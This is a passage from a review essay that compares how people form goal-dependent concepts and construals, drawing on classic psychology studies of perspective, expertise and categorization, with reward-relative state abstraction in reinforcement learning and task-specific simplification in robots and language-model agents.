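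Dieciuc and Folstein also cite a 2011 study by Kim and Murphy, who asked people to take different perspectives. This changed their judgements of what would be ideal but not of what was typical. Barsalou, by contrast, found that context can change a category's gradient, so imagining a different point of view may not always be enough to change it.

Dieciuc and Folstein conclude that both sides are right about different things. In their terms, structural typicality reflects how people store knowledge over the long term, and functional typicality reflects which parts of that knowledge they use for the task at hand. Trees normally seem more like bushes than like cars, but to someone who needs a heavy object to tie a rope to, a tree is similar to a car and not to a bush. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, similarly distinguishes the stable concepts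 people store from the context-dependent ones they form when they use them.

This compromise is probably close to the truth. The dementia findings are hard to explain if nothing about concepts is stable, but they don't rule out that people build each thought from stable knowledge to suit the moment. The compromise also implies a limit on how far goals can reshape categories. A goal can make a tree and a car equivalent for a few minutes without erasing the long experience that links trees with bushes in memory.

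### Selecting and grouping

Construals simplify a situation for a purpose by selecting some of its elements, and goal-derived categories do so by grouping elements together. For example, someone leaving a burning house might form a construal that includes the back door and the smoke on the stairs but leaves out the bookshelves. They form a category if they treat the child, the dog and the heirloom alike, as things to carry through the back door. This grouping resembles the state abstraction that computer scientists use, except that the person merges things instead of whole situations.

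Goal-derived categories and value-guided construal also work together. Value-guided construal starts from a fixed list of elements, such as the obstacles in a maze. Outside a maze, "obstacle" is a goal-derived category. For a person pulling a coffee table across the living room, it includes the couch, a toy on the floor and a sleeping dog, which have little in common except that they are in the way. The person needs some idea of what would count as an obstacle before they can decide which ones to keep in mind.

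In both cases, people rely on what they already know. The traveller in Glasgow can only consider cities they have heard of, and the person with the table can only allow for the couch if they know that couches don't move aside. Two people with the same goal but different knowledge could therefore form different construals and categories.

How a goal brings the right knowledge to mind is still largely unexplained. In 1983, Barsalou wrote that predicting which properties a goal will make relevant was perhaps one of the hardest problems about ad hoc categories, and he expected the answer to come from a theory of problem solving. Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving had not explained where a problem space comes from, which is almost the same question. In his 2026 entry, Barsalou still lists computational models of how people construct these categories as future work.

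## Do people with different purposes represent the same things differently?

The most direct way to test whether purpose shapes how people represent things is to give them the same material and different purposes. The maze studies did not do this, but other researchers have, with stories, household objects, animals and trees. Some assigned the purposes randomly in a laboratory, which makes purpose the only systematic difference between the groups, but participants hold that purpose for only a few minutes. Others compared people who have had different purposes for decades because of their work or way of life. A landscaper's interest in trees is real and lasting, but a landscaper also knows far more about trees than a student does, so knowledge could explain a difference between them.

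### A burglar and a home buyer read the same story

For *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) wrote a story about two boys who skip school and look around one boy's house. The story includes details a burglar would want to know, such as a side door that is always open and where the father keeps his coin collection, and details a home buyer would want to know, such as a damp basement and a leaky roof.

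Sixty-three students rated how important each piece of information in the story was. A third of them read it as burglars, a third as home buyers and a third with no assigned role. Students with the same role agreed closely. When the researchers split each group at random, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.91 or more. Between burglars and home buyers, the rank correlation was only 0.15. This type of rank correlation usually comes out lower than the measure used within groups, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

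The same students rated a second story, about a remote island, from the perspective of either a florist looking for somewhere to grow flowers or a shipwrecked person trying to survive. The two rankings correlated at 0.53, probably because flowers and people need some of the same things to stay alive. The effect of changing purpose therefore depends on how much the two purposes have in common.

Pichert and Anderson then tested memory by giving 113 new students two minutes to read one of the stories, followed by a 12-minute vocabulary test, and then asking them to write down what they remembered. The students recalled 48% of the information important to their own role and 25% of the unimportant information. Of the information they recalled the first time, they still remembered 68% of the important information and 53% of the unimportant information a week later.

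The home buyers were an exception. Recall correlated with importance to the assigned role at 0.57 for burglars but only 0.16 for home buyers. Some of the students assigned to be home buyers admitted they had not kept the role in mind, and few students have ever thought seriously about buying a house. An assigned purpose seems to affect recall only if people can imagine having it.

Pichert and Anderson explain the results with schemas, which, like the frames in Barsalou's account of planning, have slots for particular details. A burglary schema has slots for a way in, for avoiding detection and for loot, so it has a place for the unlocked door but not for the leaking roof. The researchers acknowledge that readers might simply pay more attention to whatever their role makes important.

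### Remembering more after changing roles

*Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (Anderson and Pichert, 1977) tested whether readers store only what their purpose requires. Thirty-nine students read the house story as either a burglar or a home buyer, then recalled it twice. About half of them switched roles before the second attempt, without rereading the story. If they had stored only what their first role required, they would have had nothing new to report after switching. The table shows how much the students recalled of 15 details that matter mainly to burglars and 13 that matter mainly to home buyers.

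| Role at first and second recall | Burglar details, first → second | Home-buyer details, first → second |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar, burglar | 68% → 69% | 39% → 35% |
| Home buyer, home buyer | 70% → 68% | 58% → 58% |
| Home buyer, burglar | 54% → 64% | 58% → 56% |
| Burglar, home buyer | 73% → 61% | 37% → 42% |

Students who switched roles recalled about 7 percentage points more of the details that had just become important. Those who kept their role recalled about 3 points fewer of the details that were still unimportant to them. The gain is only about one detail per person, but students must already have had that detail in memory.

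In a second experiment, all 16 students switched roles. Their scores rose 10 points on the newly important details and fell 21 points on the details that no longer mattered. The drop probably does not mean that they had forgotten those details, because a few students mentioned leaving out information that was irrelevant to their new role.

The gain might also have come from details that students remembered but held back at the first attempt. When the researchers asked about this in interviews, nine of the twelve students who answered insisted they had written down everything they could remember. Seven students described using the new role to search their memory. One said, "I just thought of myself as a burglar walking through the house."

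An assigned purpose therefore affects which details people can easily recall, as well as which ones they store. This complicates the evidence from the maze experiments, since someone who fails to recall an obstacle may still have stored it. However, readers may store more unneeded detail than planners do, because they have to read every sentence, while someone planning a route can ignore a whole corner of a maze.

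### Looking at the same scene for different reasons

Purpose also affects where people look. In the 1960s, the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded one viewer's eye movements over a painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family. When Yarbus asked how old the people were, the viewer looked mostly at their faces. When he asked how well off the family was, the viewer looked more at the clothes and furniture. Later researchers have tried to work out from eye movements alone which question a viewer is answering. Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) could not, but Borji and Itti (2014) reanalysed the same recordings and did somewhat better than chance.

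*Perspective taking in the human brain* (Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov, 2023) describes a brain-imaging study by Lahnakoski and colleagues. People watched the same ten-minute film clip both as detectives trying to work out who had committed a murder and as decorators considering how to improve the rooms and exteriors. The researchers measured how closely the rise and fall of activity in one viewer's brain matched that in another's. In some regions involved in vision and attention, and in part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, activity matched more closely when two viewers had the same role. Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov caution that detectives were watching people while decorators were watching furniture, so the roles differed in more than purpose.

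### Fuel, anchors and zoo animals

*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) controlled more carefully what people saw. Its 30 participants imagined that their cargo plane had crashed on a desert island. They could escape by lighting a fire to attract rescuers or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. They rated how useful each of 120 objects would be for each goal, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.12). The next day, they imagined using each object for one goal or the other while lying in a scanner.

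The researchers then asked which objects produced similar patterns of brain activity. If a region represents how useful things are, the difference between its patterns for objects $i$ and $j$ should follow

$$d_{ij} = |V_i - V_j|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the objects' ratings for the current goal. A wooden chair and a metal chair look alike, but they should produce very different patterns when a person wants to light a fire, because only one of them burns. The metal chair should then resemble a metal safe, which is just as useless.

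In a large area toward the back of the brain that processes what objects look like, each object produced a similar pattern of activity whichever goal the person had. In several regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front, the patterns reflected how useful the object was for the current goal, but not its usefulness for the other goal or its price. Castegnetti and colleagues also found patterns related to usefulness in parts of the visual system and the hippocampus, so the brain doesn't divide neatly into goal-dependent and goal-independent parts.

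One prefrontal region also represented usefulness in much the same way for both goals. The goal changed which objects ranked highly, but this region seemed to use a common scale for ranking them. Because participants were imagining a use for each object, some of the patterns might reflect how easily they could picture that use.

In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (2023), Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues studied how a change of goal affects how people represent a route. Twenty-three people learned their way around two imaginary zoos. Both zoos had the same nine animals arranged in a plus sign, with two on each arm and one in the middle, but getting around each zoo required different moves. In a brain scanner, participants saw a starting animal and a goal animal, each at the end of an arm, and planned a four-move route.

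Within a zoo, activity in the hippocampus during planning was more alike for two routes with the same goal than for two routes with the same start. Both kinds of pair overlap equally, sharing either their last three animals or their first three. The difference was modest (effect size 0.23), but it suggests that people give extra weight to where a route leads when they represent it. Activity in the early visual cortex depended on the pictures people saw, not on which zoo they were planning in.

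People also keep processing information that is irrelevant to their current purpose. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals* (Moneta, Garvert and colleagues, 2023), 35 people chose between two clouds of moving dots. Each colour and each direction of movement was worth between 10 and 70 points, and a cue showed which feature counted. Participants chose correctly about 91% of the time, but they were slower when the irrelevant feature favoured the other cloud, and the more points it would have been worth, the more it slowed them down. The prefrontal region that represented the value of the relevant feature also represented the value of the irrelevant one.

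The cue in this experiment changed every four to seven trials, so people had good reason to remember the other feature's value. People's purposes also change often outside the laboratory, so they may have the same reason to remember more than their current goal requires when they expect a new one soon.

*Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, a review, reports that in most studies, how the higher visual cortex represents an object depends fairly little on the viewer's task compared with the kind of object. Task has stronger effects in the early visual cortex, perhaps because people direct their attention to different places, and also at later stages of processing.

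### Sorting trees for a living

A few minutes in a role may not be enough to change a person's categories. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) therefore studied people who work with trees in the Chicago area, including taxonomists, who mostly do research and teaching; landscapers, who choose trees to suit a place; and parks workers, who plant, prune and remove them. Each expert sorted cards naming 48 kinds of tree into groups that "go together by nature". They then merged the groups into larger ones, divided them into smaller ones and explained their choices.

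According to the summary in *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), most of the groups were taxonomic, based on botanical kinship or physical form. Fewer were based on a goal. Landscapers made the most goal-based groups, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The parks workers' main group of this kind was weed trees, which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of maintenance. The taxonomists made no goal-based groups, and their sorting correlated with the scientific classification at 0.97.

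The design of the study may have encouraged this agreement. The words "by nature" probably make people think of botany before pruning. The names on the cards also favour botanical groups, since pin oak, bur oak and white oak obviously belong together. Landscapers still formed groups like street trees, which suggests that these categories are important to them. The study can't show how the three professions would have sorted the cards if asked to plan a park.

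### The best example of a tree

People can agree about which trees belong together but disagree about which are good examples. Lynch and colleagues asked 24 of these experts and 20 undergraduates to rate how good an example of "tree" each of the 48 species was. In Barsalou's studies, the best examples of a taxonomic category tended to be the members most similar to the rest. If this were true of trees, people would rate average trees as the best examples.

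The table shows how each group's ratings relate to each of four possible explanations, holding the other three constant. A positive number for central tendency means people preferred trees that resemble the others. The researchers measured familiarity by how well people thought they could identify each tree. Numbers in bold are statistically reliable.

| Group | Height | Weediness | Central tendency | Familiarity |
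|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomists (5) | **0.60** | **−0.50** | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Landscapers (9) | **0.57** | **−0.45** | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Parks workers (10) | 0.26 | **−0.55** | **0.31** | 0.12 |
| All experts (24) | **0.54** | **−0.59** | **0.35** | 0.11 |
| Students (20) | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.02 | **0.88** |

Experts preferred tall trees that cause little trouble. Their three best examples were the white oak, the sugar maple and the bur oak. The eastern cottonwood is the tallest species on the list, at about 88 feet, but experts had put it in a weed group 11 times and ranked it only 29th. Central tendency had a weaker but reliable effect for the experts as a whole. The paper treats the coefficients for all experts as percentages of variance explained, which overstates them. Squaring them gives about 35% for weediness, 29% for height and 12% for central tendency, each as a share of the variation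 that the other factors leave unexplained.

Students' rankings depended almost entirely on familiarity, though even this may have reflected something else, such as how often oaks and maples come up in American life. Students ranked the Amur maple first, while experts ranked it 46th. Few of the students had heard of it, but they probably assumed that any maple is like the maples they know.

Only some of the evidence supports the idea that experts see trees differently because they have different purposes. Weediness fits this explanation well, since a weed tree drops branches, clogs gutters and sprouts where nobody wants it. Height is harder to explain this way. Lynch and colleagues considered whether experts value tall trees for their shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. The researchers suggest that height matters because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants, which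 is unrelated to anyone's goals.

The taxonomists are also a problem for this explanation. They had never grouped weed trees together, and their job gives them little reason to care whether a tree blocks gutters. Yet weediness predicted their ratings about as well as those of the other professions. Correlations between the three professions' ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, while experts' ratings correlated with students' at only 0.38. The ratings depended less on which job a person did than on whether they worked with trees at all, so shared knowledge may explain as much of the difference between experts and students as purpose does.

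### Turkeys, sparrows and oaks

Purposes might differ more between groups that live very differently. The Itzaj Maya farm and hunt in Guatemala's Petén rainforest and know its plants and animals well. Atran (1999), whose work Lynch and colleagues describe, showed Itzaj adults and University of Michigan students pictures of 104 Central American birds. In both groups, small perching birds such as sparrows were the most similar on average to the other birds. The students considered these the "true" birds, but the Itzaj chose turkeys and their relatives, explaining that the wild turkey is beautiful and has tasty meat.

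The two groups therefore agreed about which birds are most like other birds, but their different purposes led them to disagree about which are the best examples. An Itzaj hunter's interest in turkeys did not make turkeys seem like average birds.

People also have to choose how finely to divide living things, and researchers expected the Itzaj and Americans to differ in this. A red oak, for example, is also an oak, a tree and a plant. Psychologists look for the level that gives people the most information for the least detail. In a 1976 study by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, people listed an average of 3 features shared by all furniture, 9 for a type of furniture such as tables and 10.3 for a narrower type such as kitchen tables, so most of the information was already available at the level of tables. For living things, Rosch's students at Berkeley gained the most information at the level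 of "tree" and "fish". Anthropologists working in traditional societies had found that the important level was one step lower, at "oak" and "trout".

In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) examined whether this difference extended to how people draw inferences. They asked Northwestern University students, for example, how likely it was that all fish have an enzyme that all trout have, and asked the Itzaj similar questions about unfamiliar diseases in local species. The best level for inference is the most general one at which people remain confident. If that level depended on familiarity with nature, it should have been "oak" for the Itzaj and "tree" for the students.

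It was the "oak" and "trout" level for both. Confidence was high for conclusions about all oaks but much lower for conclusions about all trees. Students who probably could not have recognised most of these species still expected oaks to share hidden properties.

Coley, Medin and colleagues suspect that the two groups reached the same level in different ways. The Itzaj can rely on experience, while the students may rely on language. English has a single word for oaks but names their subtypes by adding words to it, as in "northern red oak". Someone who has never looked closely at a tree can learn from this pattern that "oak" is a useful category for reasoning. If so, people can learn to divide up the world in the same way without sharing the activities that make those divisions useful.

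### Who catches a new disease?

The Itzaj and the students differed much more when they had to judge evidence. Suppose one new disease affects two very different mammals, another affects two similar ones, and you have to judge which is more likely to affect all mammals. People who reason from similarity alone should choose the first, because two very different species better represent mammals as a whole. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1997 study in which American students chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time and the Itzaj only 38% of the time. The Itzaj thought about how a disease would spread. For instance, two similar animals may live in different habitats and so carry it further.

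This difference could be cultural, so Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) gave American tree experts the same kind of problem about tree diseases. The experts did not choose the diverse pair more often than chance. In 56% of their explanations, they mentioned causes or ecology, such as where a species grows and how well it resists disease. They came from the same country as the students but reasoned more like the Itzaj, which suggests that the difference came from knowledge rather than culture.

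People with this knowledge use it for some questions and not others, even when the questions are about the same things. Shafto and Coley (2003) told commercial fishermen that two sea creatures shared either an unspecified property or a new disease, and asked which other creatures would have it too. The creatures were the same in both cases. For the property, the fishermen chose similar creatures, as students did. For the disease, they were especially likely to choose the animals that eat the infected ones, but did not favour the animals that the infected ones eat, so they were evidently reasoning that disease travels up the food chain.

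Experts may also fall back on reasoning from similarity when they are in a hurry. Baraff and Coley asked musicians and people without musical training to rate arguments about composers, such as the argument that if Bach and Beethoven use a certain technique, Mozart does too. Judged by similarity, this argument is strong, but it becomes weak if Bob Marley and John Lennon replace Bach and Beethoven. Musicians who had at least 15 seconds to think rated the strong arguments only slightly higher than the weak ones, at 4.18 and 3.53 on a seven-point scale, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Different musicians, who had to answer quickly, gave ratings of 4.24 and 3.02, close to the 4.02 and 3.00 that untrained people gave under the same time pressure. Each group had only 11 musicians, so this result is only suggestive.

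### Why people's concepts stay so similar

Purpose most strongly affects which parts of their knowledge people use. It changes which details seem important, which ones come to mind and which relations guide an inference. It also influences what counts as a good example, although the tree studies cannot separate its effect from that of knowledge. It has much less effect on what people can recognise and which things they consider alike. Even people who make special categories for their work, as landscapers do, seem to keep the ordinary ones as well.

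This common core could mean that some human concepts don't depend on purpose at all, or that people share certain categories because they serve many purposes. Knowing that a tree is an oak helps a person predict how it will grow, which diseases it may catch and what its wood is like. Such a category is worth having whatever one's purpose is at the moment, so people whose goals change from hour to hour may still settle on much the same general categories.

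The people in these studies also resemble one another in most other respects. In terms of $\phi^*(E, R, L)$, an Itzaj farmer and a Michigan student have similar senses and memory limits. Their long-term goals overlap as well, since both need to eat, stay healthy and get along with other people. Their agreement about sparrows and oaks therefore shows that human concepts stay similar despite the fairly small differences in purpose among humans. It doesn't show which of these shared conditions the agreement depends on.

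Researchers could extend the tree study to test how fundamental the differences between professions are. They could ask taxonomists, landscapers and parks workers to sort the same 48 cards twice, once by nature and once to choose trees for a city street. If the taxonomists' second sorting were similar to the landscapers', the professions would differ mainly in which categories they normally use. If it were not, the researchers could tell the taxonomists which trees tolerate salt and which grow into power lines, to see whether they had lacked only that knowledge.

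## How do human construals compare with the reward-relative abstractions of machines?

People have similar senses and memories, but a machine's senses, memory and purpose can all differ from theirs. Comparing people with machines therefore helps separate the effect of the goal on a simplification from the effect of the planner's limits. The most precise theory of machine simplification comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

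A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns each state to an abstract state. Abel gives the example of an agent that has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Its position across the hallway makes no difference to what it should do, so it can track only its position along the hallway. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 20 long, this abstraction reduces 100 states to 20.

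### When two situations count as the same

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the existing methods of state abstraction into five types according to what each one preserves. Walsh and colleagues summarise the classification. Three of the types show most clearly where the reward function comes in. They differ in what has to be true before the agent may treat two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, as one:

- To preserve rewards and transitions, every action must earn the same immediate reward in both states, and must have the same probability of leading to each abstract state. Researchers call this relation bisimulation.
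- To preserve optimal action values, every action $a$ must have the same long-run value in both states, so that $Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a)$.
- To preserve only the best action, some single action must be best in both states.

The long-run value in the second condition is

$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')$$

which is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on.

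The conditions become weaker down the list, so the groups can become larger. The first requires rewards to match one by one. The second requires only their totals to match, so an action that earns a point now can match one that earns slightly more later. Under the third, rewards matter only through their effect on which action is best. All three depend on the reward function. Even under bisimulation, the strictest, the agent could merge every state into one if nothing earned any reward.

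The two remaining types are variations on the main ones. One preserves the value of every action under every policy, and the other preserves the best action and its value. Walsh and colleagues compare the second of these with two of the main types in a small grid world that also has a numerical colour and counter. The agent can raise either number at any time, but doing so only loses points, and raising the colour loses more the higher it already is. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values has to keep the colour, because it affects the value of an action the agent should never take. An abstraction that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the agent's two coordinates, and one that preserves the best action alone keeps only the horizontal coordinate.

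This last abstraction is the smallest, but an agent that plans with it can end up with a worse plan. Suppose a robot has to choose between two rooms. The best action in both is to hand over a parcel, which earns 10 points in the far room and 1 point in the near one. If the robot merges the rooms because they share a best action, the simplified task no longer includes the difference in reward, so the robot goes to the near room. This is a problem only when the robot has to work out its plan from the simplified task, since a best plan that was already known could still be written in terms of the merged groups.

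Value-guided construal also evaluates a representation only by the actions it leads to. It avoids this problem because the planner's score depends on how well a plan made within the construal works in the real task, so a construal that merged the two rooms would score badly.

### A robot with a red or a blue parcel

A delivery robot works along a corridor with ten places, the last of which is the depot. The robot carries either a red or a blue parcel, so there are 20 states. It can move forward, move back, or put the parcel down, which ends the round. Each move loses the robot 0.04 points, and it can earn 1 point only by putting the parcel down at the depot.

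If any parcel earns the point, colour has no effect on the rewards or on the results of any action, so the red and blue versions of each place merge and 20 states become 10. If only red parcels earn the point, the abstraction keeps colour. Colour matters at the depot because a red parcel earns 1 point there and a blue one earns 0, and everywhere else because it determines whether the trip is worth making. The table gives the smallest possible number of abstract states in each case.

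| What the abstraction preserves | Any parcel earns the point | Only red parcels earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 10 | 11 |
| Optimal action values | 10 | 11 |
| Best action only | 2 | 2 |

The number is 11 rather than 20 because a blue parcel is worthless at all ten places, so the robot can treat those places as one. In the bottom row, the two groups are "move forward" and "put the parcel down" whichever parcels count, but their members change. If all parcels count, the robot puts a parcel down only at the depot, but if only red ones count, it also puts down a blue parcel immediately, wherever it is.

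A person who had to deliver parcels of any colour would presumably ignore the colour too. Value-guided construal predicts this, since keeping the colour in mind takes effort and does not affect the plan. The person might still notice the colour, as people noticed the irrelevant feature of the moving dots. But when the purpose and the relevant facts are this simple, the theories of human and machine simplification both imply that the same detail should be dropped.

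### The same reward at a different price

Now suppose that only red parcels earn the point, that half of all parcels are blue, and that the robot always starts five moves from the depot. A robot that ignores colour does best by carrying every parcel to the depot. It wastes 0.2 points on each blue parcel, so tracking colour would gain an average of 0.1 points per parcel.

Whether this is worth doing depends on the penalty for representing the colour. A planner that loses 1 point for it should leave the colour out, and one that loses 0.001 should keep it. Both planners have the same reward function and work in the same corridor, so they represent the task differently only because their limits, $L$ in $\phi^*(E, R, L)$, differ.

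As in value-guided construal, high enough stakes would make the colour worth tracking even for a planner with a penalty of 1 for tracking it. The exact abstractions of Li, Walsh and Littman have no such threshold. They keep the colour however little reward it adds, and multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which states they group together.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, turns the trade-off into a setting that an engineer can adjust. Apart from a separate weight for information about actions, his method looks for the abstraction that minimises

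$$\text{information kept} + \beta \times \text{error}$$

where the error measures how different the merged situations are for the purposes of planning. With a small $\beta$ the abstraction is coarse, and with a large one it is fine, although the rewards are the same throughout. Bisimulation is the special case in which each state belongs to exactly one group and the error is zero.

Rosas also changes the level of detail as the agent learns. He proves that the error in the agent's estimates of value is at most

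$$\frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1 - \gamma}$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified task, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an abstraction error of 0.01 means the estimates can be wrong by as much as 1, even if the agent has solved the simplified task perfectly. Rosas has the agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error falls below the abstraction error, because extra detail would bring little benefit before then. The same agent, with the same purpose, can thus have a coarse abstraction early in training and a fine one later.

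Another way to model a limit is to fix the agent's capacity in advance. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) restricts how many bits of its beliefs an agent can use to choose an action, which limits how close to optimal it can get. In the delivery example, distinguishing all 20 states would take about 4.3 bits if they were equally common, while distinguishing "move forward" from "put the parcel down" takes at most 1 bit. An agent with a very small capacity could therefore still act perfectly if someone had already worked out which states belong in which group.

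For storing parcel numbers, people are probably the planners with a penalty of 1 per detail and machines the ones with a penalty of 0.001, since a computer stores numbers with very little effort. This may not hold for other details, such as which of several toppled boxes is about to slide. People can often see this at a glance, while a robot's controller may need a long calculation to predict it. If so, the penalties vary with the kind of detail, and neither planner's abstraction would simply be a coarser version of the other's.

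### Losing something and losing nothing

A person who leaves the couch out of a construal loses information that could have mattered, whereas an agent can merge states by bisimulation without losing anything it needs. This difference comes mostly from the two theories, not from a basic difference between people and machines. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions don't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. For example, a robot with a camera never sees the same state twice in a real corridor, because the floors are scuffed and the light changes. Abel and colleagues therefore study abstractions that also merge situations that are similar but not identical.

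Practical machine abstractions are therefore usually lossy, like human ones. But machines can also have a guarantee, such as Rosas's bound, on how much reward a simplification could lose. Such a guarantee requires some measure of how different the merged situations are. People planning a route across a living room have no comparable guarantee, and may not notice that they left out an obstacle until they walk into it.

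### One task or many

Ho and colleagues model people as choosing a construal afresh for each maze, and Chen and colleagues model them as assembling one while they plan. By contrast, a reinforcement learning program typically learns its abstraction over long training. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes methods that train neural networks to place states close together when they are nearly equivalent under bisimulation.

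Finding an exact abstraction in advance can be as hard as solving the task. An agent can't group states by their optimal action values until it knows those values, and by then it hardly needs the abstraction. The search for the ideal construal faces the same difficulty. Walsh and colleagues accept the high price because an agent can reuse the result. Their method has five steps:

1. Solve a sample of related tasks.
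2. Find a good abstraction for each.
3. Note which features each abstraction depends on.
4. Keep any feature that mattered in at least one task.
5. Use only those features in new tasks.

If the delivery robot trains on a mixture of tasks, and red parcels are special in just one of them, it will keep track of colour in every task, including those where any parcel counts. Its abstraction depends on all the rewards used in training, not just the current one. People's stable categories may have formed in a similar way, from the many purposes they have had. The closest human counterpart to a trained abstraction may therefore be a concept such as "oak", while a construal is closer to the further selection a person makes from such concepts for one task.

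Only some machine methods produce reward-relative representations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models with Configurable Perception* that many recent systems plan with general-purpose visual features, which stay the same across tasks. Such a system encodes the parcel's colour along with everything else in view.

### Machines that simplify for the task at hand

Engineers have recently built systems that simplify separately for each task, mainly because irrelevant detail makes robots and language models slow or unreliable. Shen and colleagues give their system a description of the task in words, which determines what it encodes from a camera image, so the same image produces different representations for different tasks. They tested it by adding up to eight moving distractors that looked like the target. With eight, the system kept 83.8% of the success rate it had with none,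 while competing systems kept 42.0%. Training the competitors on scenes with distractors did not reliably restore their performance.

The task description in these tests identifies the target, such as one block among several similar ones. Selecting that target is simpler than forming a construal, which requires a person to work out that an obstacle matters even though nobody mentioned it.

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) a cluttered scene and a goal. The model lists the objects that matter and groups those that a robot can treat as one object. In one scene, a robot has to push a plastic letter G to a new position on a crowded table. The model leaves out the letters S, T and R, merges A, E and I into a single object, and keeps P and D as separate obstacles. It selects and groups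 objects, as people do with construals and goal-derived categories. If the robot fails, the model receives a report of the failure and revises its choice.

Simplification saved a lot of time when the robot's controller had to calculate every possible contact. With seven objects on the table, the controller took more than 4,000 seconds on average without simplification, and between about 40 and 135 seconds with it, whatever the number of objects. Simplification also helped a robot policy that learned from images. Extra bowls on the table had reduced its success rate from 0.85 to 0.5. When Liao and colleagues erased the irrelevant objects from its camera image, the rate rose to 0.69.

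In one example, the robot could reach its target only by first moving an object that was some distance away. A rule that kept the nearest objects left this one out, but the language model included it. Ho and colleagues designed their critical mazes around similarly distant but relevant obstacles. However, Liao and colleagues present the case as an anecdote, and they instructed the model to include anything that obstructed the goal objects or lay near them. For one type of controller, they also limited it to four objects. The engineers therefore supplied that limit and much of the rule for deciding what was relevant.

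Other systems use a language model to simplify a task that is already written out in symbols. *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024) gives an example similar to the delivery robot. In a grid world of rooms and doors, the language model ignored the colour of doors that were already open and treated irrelevant objects as walls. In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026), a language model removes objects and actions that the goal probably doesn't require, and a conventional planning program then solves the reduced task. The program checks that the reduced task has a solution, but the plan may fail in the original task if the language model omitted something relevant, as in the couch problem.

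### Paying by the word

The closest formal match to value-guided construal comes from research on language models that act over many steps. Such a model usually receives a complete record of everything it has seen and done, which grows with each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced this record with a short summary that a small program updates after each action. They looked for the program $\phi$ that maximises

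$$J(\phi) - \lambda T(\phi)$$

where $J$ is how often the agent succeeds with that summary, $T$ is the average length of its input in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\lambda$ is the price per token. The value of representation has the same form, with utility in place of success and the number of causes and effects in place of tokens. Chittepu and colleagues added the requirement that success on the training tasks stay above 90% of what the agent achieves with the full record.

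This requirement is weaker than any in Li, Walsh and Littman's classification. The agent may act differently than before, as long as it succeeds about as often. Across repeated tests on ten families of household and science tasks, its success rate averaged 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full record, a difference that could be due to chance.

How much the agent could leave out varied greatly between tasks:

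| Task family | Tokens with the full record | Tokens with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 281 | 82 |
| Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 561 | 167 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 430 | 402 |
| Science: classification | 395 | 169 |
| Science: forces | 394 | 412 |

The contents of the summaries also varied by task. When the task was to put an object somewhere, the summary held the agent's location, the places it had already searched, where the target was, and whether the agent was holding it. Other household tasks added properties such as cleanliness or temperature, and the science tasks added stages of an animal's development or the settings of a device. For the tasks with two objects and the tasks about forces, the search found little that was better than a record of recent events. A better search might have found a shorter summary, so this doesn't prove that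 those tasks need more detail.

A language model proposed programs for these summaries. Chittepu and colleagues tested each program by running the agent with it, then had the model revise and combine the better ones. The first proposal met the requirements in only two of the ten families. Finding out what this agent could safely forget therefore took repeated trials, whereas people seem to reach a usable construal of a new maze within seconds. The comparison is uneven, though, because people come to the maze with a lifetime of practice with space and obstacles.

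### Where the parts come from

In value-guided construal, researchers supply the list of causes and effects, whereas neural networks can learn their own features from data. For example, Shen and colleagues build on general-purpose visual features that a network learned from images. Such features may not correspond to objects or causes that a person would name.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears. People also learned their objects and causes at some point, and the theory treats the list as fixed for convenience. Many machine systems also start from parts that people chose. Liao and colleagues' model selects from named objects, and the programs that Chittepu and colleagues found are readable code with variables for places and containers, so a person can check directly what either system has kept. The parts that a person or a neural network uses are harder to inspect.

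Machines can also form groups for a given purpose. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) describes a vision system that sorts pictures according to a context, such as what the people in them are doing. Choosing from names suggested by a language model, the system correctly named one group "fixing a bike" but gave the name "climbing" to a group of pictures of people cutting vegetables. Someone has to give the system the context, whereas Barsalou's traveller derives it from a plan.

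### Do language and vision models form construals as people do?

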